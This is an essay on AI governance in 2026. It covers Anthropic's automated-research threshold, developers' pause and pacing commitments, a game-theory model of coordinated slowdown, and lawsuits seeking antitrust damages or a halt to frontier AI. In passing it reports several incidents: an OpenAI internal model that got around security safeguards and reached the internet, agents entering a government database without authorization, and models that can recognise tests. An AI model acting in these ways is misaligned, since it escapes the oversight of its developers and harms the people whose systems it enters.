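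The same arithmetic fails for misalignment if a model can recognise a test, because 15,000 good answers under observation show little about how it behaves unobserved. Ordinary capability tests are also becoming less useful. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". By August its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by the evaluation group METR, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

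These are good reasons not to let a single number decide whether to release a model, but weaker reasons to ignore the number altogether. A developer could promise that if its safety researchers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose above a chosen level, its board would have to approve any further training and publish its reasons. The directors would then have to respond to the estimate, even though it would still be a guess.

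### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic has already agreed to act on one kind of forecast. Its threshold for automated research applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, provided automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

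A doubling, in this definition, means as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, it would make an 81-fold gain (9²) in a year. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

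On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the share-sale filing. In October the company had warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it admitted that this had already occurred. The November version dropped a sentence that said none of Anthropic's current models exceeded the threshold, although a document dated the day before said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not exceed it.

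The threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments, and central logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for signs of sabotage. Anthropic must also become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to do so, and report on all this with at least one external reviewer. None of these commitments requires a pause, and Anthropic had already announced in April that it had launched the security projects. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom, and in the filing the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

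The wording also leaves a loophole. Several of the policy's stronger commitments, including the promises to delay, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. In November the company said its rate of progress had met the threshold but didn't say any particular model had, so it could argue that it has no highly capable model yet. Anthropic should close this loophole, because it wrote the forecast into the threshold so that it would act before such a model exists.

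METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already questioned how Anthropic applied the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. In the public report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the speedup just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

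METR calculated from a leading indicator in the private report that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. "Less than 2" was true, but METR reasonably thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more. The disagreement was more about candour than the verdict, since Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

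By October the evidence was stronger. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and they attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the private evidence.

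Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. His reason for secrecy is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the total risk. But the public then has to trust the reviewers, so their independence matters more. In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR expected different terms in future.

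### What the law adds

GovAI describes the companies' own frontier safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of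 certain kinds, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for that risk.

California's SB 53 thus makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding, but the company writes those promises and can change them. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for complying with SB 53, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

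SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. An executive could break this rule by calling the risk negligible while knowing that the company had assessed it as higher, but not by stating a sincere p(doom), however high.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard was close to negligence law, but it would have been enforceable before anyone was hurt. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million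 for later ones.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, the maximum is about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and proceed only if the risk is within that limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

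The code comes closest to making a developer act on its own estimate of danger. But it lets developers express the estimate in words such as "moderate" and choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. It also concerns the risk from a particular model, so a developer could accept that risk as low while its chief executive put the chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole at 25 percent.

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure laws are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, when the risks were still unclear. He now wants mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. A company that believes this can't treat compliance with current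 laws as proof that it is doing enough.

### Frameworks compared with reasonable care

| | Developers' frameworks | Negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the duty | A model reaches a listed threshold | The developer's conduct foreseeably endangers people |
| How much care | The safeguards the developer chose | What a reasonably careful developer would do |
| Rivals' lower standards | Can loosen some commitments | Evidence of custom, but no excuse |
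| Who decides | Usually the chief executive | A judge or jury |
| When | Before release or further training | After someone is hurt |
| A leader's stated probability | Almost no effect | Evidence that the developer knew of the danger |

A developer can comply with its framework and still be negligent. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Under the Hand formula, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected harm. The benefits easily justify the risks, but if a $1 billion safeguard would cut the expected harm by $10 billion, reasonable care still requires the developer to buy it.

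A developer that breaks its own safety framework isn't automatically negligent. Most American courts let a jury hear that a company ignored its own safety rules, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because a company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. A plaintiff can still quote a specific promise, so lawyers have a reason to prefer vague words like "strive" and "consider". Courts can weaken that incentive by letting the jury see rivals' more specific frameworks as evidence of industry custom.

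## Promises to slow down or stop

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because it expected its rivals to carry on. A pause commitment is a promise to stop or slow development when stated conditions are met. A company can promise to stop alone, promise to stop if its rivals do, agree with them to slow down together, or ask governments to make slowing possible. Developers now mostly talk about pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities across several companies so that safety work can keep up.

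### What a company has to specify

A company that promises to pause "if necessary" can always decide that it isn't necessary. To bind itself, it has to say what triggers the pause, which activities will stop, who will check that they have stopped, how long the pause will last, what has to happen before work restarts, and what the company loses if it breaks the promise.

| | Stop alone | Stop if rivals do | Slow together | Ask governments to act |
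|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Its model fails a named test | Named rivals stop | Any member's model fails a shared test | A bill meets published criteria |
| Scope | Training, internal use or release | Whatever the rivals stop | The same limit for every member | The legal powers it will support |
| Verification | Outside evaluators on its premises | Evaluators at every company | One auditor for all members | Public lobbying records |
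| Duration | A fixed minimum | As long as rivals comply | A fixed, renewable term | Until the law takes effect |
| Restart condition | Evaluators confirm the fix | The same, or a rival restarts | The auditor confirms the fix | It may drop its support only if the bill changes substantially |
| Cost of breaking it | Money held in escrow | Money held in escrow | Damages owed to other members | Lost trust among staff and legislators |

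*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out the most developed plan for developers to slow down together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after the danger had been analysed and safeguards were in place. The plan depends on tests that Anthropic says are becoming less informative. Announcing a failure would also tell rivals that the capability was within reach, so developers would have to trust one another not to pursue it.

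### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing without asking the leader to slow down. The leader would then have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to trigger the clause, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The charter provides no outside check on that decision and no penalty for ignoring the clause.

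OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the condition. Anthropic looks like an obvious candidate, because it says it puts safety first and has told investors that AI is dramatically speeding up its research. But Altman has offered only to slow down alongside Anthropic, a much smaller concession than helping it win.

### From July to November 2026

Anthropic had already raised a joint pause in June, four months after dropping its earlier pledge. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said in February that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* summarises the June position as a willingness to pause only if frontier competitors verifiably did the same. That wording doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing if they do. Fudan University adds that Anthropic planned to bring officials, scientists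 and competitors together to discuss how a pause could work.

In July's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that could slow automated AI research. Amodei signed it, but neither he nor any other signatory promised to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

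On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and thought that using this time for alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

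*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei's rivals answered him within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in an interview released that day he said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The only specific commitment was to the evaluators. Anthropic made it and Altman promised to match it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

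OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Fortune described a training pause in late September as the company's second. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but they were responses to security failures, so they don't yet show that the company would slow development when its models are working as intended.

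In Mowshowitz's reading of its October share-sale filing, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that other pacing measures would have to apply across the industry. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI. Investors therefore had reason to expect that Anthropic would not slow down much on its own.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz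 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking unilaterally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January to better protect their weights and improve their alignment. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

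### What the companies have bound themselves to

| Company | Commitment | Action since July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before new frontier models help improve later ones | Began working with evaluators; delayed pretraining; paused general releases; moved staff |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Delayed training after a security failure; put off its share sale |
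| Google DeepMind | None specified in Hassabis's September reply | Held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company | None specified in Musk's September reply | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the closest of these to a complete pause commitment. It has a trigger (finishing a model that advances the frontier), a scope (research to make later models more capable) and a duration, and the embedded evaluators could check compliance. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and has announced no penalty for ending it. Its restart condition is weaker still, because the wait ends on the fifteenth day whatever the company has learned. The pretraining delay has a better restart condition, which depends on progress in security and alignment, but Anthropic itself decides whether that progress is good enough.

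The pause on general releases will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers that catch misuse. This addresses the danger from customers but does much less about a model that escapes during internal use, which is the danger behind Hubinger's warning and much of Amodei's case for pacing.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and he wants the car to stop.

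To test the complaint, he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. The 60 to 90 days he proposes for the law would give 360 to 540 days, roughly what he asked for. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. By Amodei's own standard, then, Anthropic's voluntary limit is a trial of the mechanism but can't provide the time he says is necessary.

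Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, since if Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead.

### Why slowing depends on trust

Game theorists call a situation an "assurance game" when people would rather cooperate, but only if they can count on each other. Suppose two AI firms can each slow down or race. Each gets 4 points of commercial value if both make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. Both firms also lose one point for every percentage point that racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. If racing by either firm or both adds two percentage points, one firm's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the mirror image.

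| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | 4 | 0 |
| Firm races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows, slowing gives the firm 4 and racing gives it 3, so it does better by slowing. If the rival races, racing gives the firm 2 and slowing gives it 0, so it does better by racing. Both firms would rather slow together than race together, but they will race if each expects the other to.

Let *p* be the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival slows. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so the firm should slow only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the firm has three rivals and all of them must slow for the arrangement to work, it should slow only if it thinks each is more than about 87 percent likely to do so, assuming they decide independently.

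Evaluators can reduce how much a firm needs to trust its rival. If they caught a cheat early enough for the honest firm to catch up, slowing alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the firm would need only a 50 percent chance that its rival would slow. Adding a one-point penalty for racing while the other firm slows would reduce that to a third. Amodei therefore had good reason to start with evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors some regulators place alongside a bank's staff. If only one company admits evaluators, it becomes easier to trust but still can't see what its rivals are doing.

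The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing adds less than one percentage point to the risk. At half a point, a firm that races alone gets 4.5, more than the 4 it would get if both slowed down, so it should race whatever its rival does. It would break a pact even if it trusted its rival to keep it. Executives who think the danger is small are therefore unreliable partners unless a law or contract penalises cheating. Those who think racing is very dangerous have more reason to keep their word. But the relevant number is the risk that racing adds, which can't be inferred from Amodei's 25 percent.

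### China and Washington

Even if Anthropic trusted every American rival to slow down, it could still worry about Chinese ones. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over China allows. If they slowed by more than that, he thinks, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If the lead were six months, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up nearly a quarter of it, and the year or two he hopes for would be two to four times as long as the lead. The lead should shrink by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models would slow down too. Export controls on chips could also lengthen the lead. Still, an American slowdown can't give Amodei all the time he wants unless the lead is longer than most people think or China slows down too.

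Amodei proposes trying for the easier agreements with China first. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing of models before release, and finally a speed limit on self-improving AI. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors could count missile silos by satellite, but satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline would help in an emergency but wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

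The American government has been another obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. ABC News cites pushback from President Trump, and the White House doesn't want to lose the country's edge over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks overlooks the assurance game, in which a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first. But his dare is fair for small steps that a company can reasonably take by itself, and Anthropic took several of those in November.

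### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and argue that slower progress makes those subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

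The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

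The weakest part of the case is the evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting that companies actually agreed, and can't rely on similar behaviour alone. Musk's comment that "Dario is right" doesn't specify a speed, date or product. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but how useful depends on whether the companies were discussing how to make models safe or how fast to improve them.

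If the plaintiffs could prove an agreement on development speed, safety might be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because, they argued, price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could reply that a shared safety standard helps customers because an unsafe model is a worse product, though this argument supports a common safety test better than a common limit on development speed.

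Companies face much less legal risk when they lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to joint petitions to the government. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation. A company can also decide independently to slow down. The suit therefore threatens agreements to slow together, and perhaps public offers to slow if others do.

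Companies that also sell in Europe would need more than an American waiver, and according to Constantin they have nobody there to ask for an equivalent. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and want properly structured safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily start discussing prices. Limiting the waiver to safety tests and waiting periods, having officials attend, and publishing the minutes would reduce that danger.

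### Critics who want less slowing, and critics who want more

Sacks worries about losing to China, and the subscribers in *Buist* worry about getting less for their money. Karpf would accept a slowdown but doesn't want Amodei to run it, and thinks governments should regulate companies that are racing for market share and investment. He also observes that Anthropic is currently winning, which strengthens his objection because a limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the leader's position. Anthropic could partly answer this objection by accepting rules that make the company with the most capable model wait longest.

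Some people want more restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders is pressing for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's legislative plan but thinks the safety standard Anthropic is encouraging others to match is "still woefully inadequate". On that view, a slower race to the same standard might still end in disaster.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contends that investors who expect rapid growth won't allow a company to pause alone. But Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to the cover of its filing, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore couldn't easily overrule a pause. Parekh reports that the share price also rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Anthropic announced its delay. One morning's trading proves little,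 especially about how investors would react to a year's delay. The company's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion in October, probably limit its ability to pause more than its shareholders do, because suppliers will expect payment whether or not Anthropic is training a model.

### Whether a high estimate requires a conditional promise

A developer that would lose too much by stopping alone could still promise to stop if its rivals did. It seems to give up almost nothing by making this promise. If the rivals refuse, it carries on as before, and if they accept, it gets an outcome it says it prefers. In the assurance game, its payoff rises from 2 points to 4 if they accept. An executive who announces a 25 percent chance of disaster and blames competition for the speed of development should therefore explain any refusal to make such a promise.

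A high estimate of total risk doesn't show that slowing down would reduce it. Someone could believe that disaster is 25 percent likely however fast companies go, or that an American slowdown would hand the lead to a more reckless Chinese developer. The duty to slow down therefore depends on believing that a joint slowdown would make people safer. Amodei has said that it would, and Altman has agreed that pacing is needed, so the argument applies to both, even though Altman has never given a percentage. It doesn't apply to LeCun unless the evidence shows he is wrong about the danger.

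The promise also has some drawbacks. A rival might pretend to stop, so the developer has to insist on inspection, and *Buist* shows that lawyers can present a public offer to slow down as the first half of an illegal agreement. Amodei could reduce the legal risk by making his promise to the government. For example, Anthropic could promise to begin a 60-day wait on the day any agency requires OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to do the same, and not to sue to delay the rule or lobby to weaken it. That goes further than endorsing a principle, because it names the companies and the length of the wait, and anyone could see whether Anthropic had kept its word.

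A developer can also make a conditional promise worthless by choosing a condition that nobody will meet. If Anthropic promised to stop once every other AI company had verifiably done so, one uncooperative start-up would release it from the promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports GovAI's view that a commitment a company won't follow is worse than an honest statement of its limits. The developer should therefore limit the condition to the smallest group of rivals whose restraint would make slowing worthwhile, and explain why it needs each of them.

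## Whether a court can order a halt on the strength of developers' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. They want a judge to order a halt. In a separate antitrust suit, which Huamani reported in September, consumers accuse developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

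Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs want an order with two parts, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day they filed. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Anthropic has told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, so the second part would hurt it in particular.

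A day after the lawsuit was filed, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant. Meta declined to comment and the other defendants didn't immediately reply to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### What the warnings are meant to prove

The plaintiffs first use the warnings to show that the developers knew of the danger. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Musk on "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need to keep control of superintelligence. None of these statements contains a percentage, but showing knowledge does not require one. Knowledge matters because California courts have held companies liable for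 a public nuisance they knowingly helped to create. In 2017 an appeals court upheld such a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

To show the size of the danger, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's 25 percent estimate and Anthropic's admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. They overreach when they say the defendants assign "intolerably high odds" to outcomes that include the death of every human being. Of the four chief executives they quote at the start, only Amodei gave a percentage, and he wasn't describing extinction. Hubinger's estimate fits their description much better. The plaintiffs also quote a blog post that Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, which is poor evidence of what the company knows now.

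The plaintiffs allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. The obvious evidence is Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he was talking about future systems. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as inability to control it. Nobody can predict exactly how an aircraft or a drug will behave either. The comparison helps developers less than it seems to, because regulators make aircraft and drug companies prove that their controls work before selling anything.

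Besides the developers' warnings, the plaintiffs describe the attack on Hugging Face, an agent's unauthorized entry into an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library. A judge can examine these incidents without deciding whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe to believe.

### The Unfair Competition Law

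California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Despite its name, the law covers much more than competition between businesses. The nonprofits rely on the words "unlawful" and "unfair".

Under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff can ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks almost any other statute, even if that statute gives private citizens no right to sue. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit in which plaintiffs accused OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence through ChatGPT. The nonprofits argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a large number of people. They could also cite the state's computer-crime law over the hacking incidents, but most of its offences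 require someone to act knowingly, and a developer will say that it never told its agents to break in. No California statute forbids building superintelligence, so their challenge to that practice depends on nuisance or on the "unfair" branch.

California courts disagree about what "unfair" means in suits that don't involve competitors. Some judges weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice, much as the Hand formula weighs risks against burdens. Others require a violation of a public policy found in a specific law. A third group asks whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A developer's stated probability bears on how much harm to expect, so it helps most under the first and third tests and does little to establish the legal violation required by the second.

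A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. Voters added this requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing on behalf of people who had suffered nothing. The nonprofits say they meet it because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports.

That claim has good support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association had spent staff time helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy on referrals, and California's Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property. The spending must serve a mission the group already had, and it can't be the cost of preparing the lawsuit. Only one of the plaintiff groups has to meet both conditions. The developers will ask when each group began working on AI, and whether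 it spent the money in response to present harms or out of fear of future models.

Federal courts are less willing to accept standing that groups claim this way, which is one reason to sue in state court. The developers might try to move the case to federal court, but Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's consumer-protection suit to state court for lack of jurisdiction. California's attorney general could avoid the standing problem, since public prosecutors can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything.

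A plaintiff who wins under this law can get an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. A judge decides the case without a jury, so the developers have less reason to fear losing because of the word "extinction."

### Whether a forecast shows that harm is imminent

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were doubtful about suing before an AI disaster happens. Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm but usually want more than a plaintiff's fear that something might happen. Amodei's 25 percent is weak evidence on this point because he gave no time span. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade, spread evenly, means about a 2 percent chance of extinction during a two-year lawsuit. Christiano's 10 percent within a year suggests much greater urgency, though he wasn't speaking for OpenAI.

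The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975). Reserve Mining was dumping 67,000 tons of iron-ore waste a day into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Nobody could show that the water had made anyone ill. A federal appeals court said it could not find that harm was more likely than not, but held that the danger was serious enough to require the company to end the dumping. The trial judge had ordered the plant closed immediately, but the appeals court refused to do so and gave the company time to move its waste disposal to land.

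The nonprofit plaintiffs can argue that a court need not find extinction more likely than not, because the court in *Reserve Mining* did not require that finding for cancer. But that court was applying a pollution statute that expressly covered discharges "endangering" health, and it had medical evidence about how asbestos causes disease. The plaintiffs have no comparable AI statute. Their best answer is that some of the harm has already happened. An agent's break-in to a government database is a present interference with property, and the developers are openly working on more capable agents.

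The companies can reply that they have already slowed down. After Florida asked for an order against OpenAI, a spokesman said the company's training pause would last until its most capable models had more safeguards. A voluntary pause makes an emergency order less urgent, but it doesn't remove the case for a permanent order, because OpenAI intends to resume training.

### What a judge could actually order

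The nonprofits' request is far broader than anything a court has yet ordered an AI developer to do.

| Who asked | What the order would do | Position when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| A woman suing OpenAI, April 2026 | Keep one man's ChatGPT account locked | Granted until a hearing on 6 May |
| Florida, September 2026 | Bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight | Pending |
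| Eight states, October 2026 | Bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned | Filed |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Bar five developers from building or deploying more capable systems | Filed |

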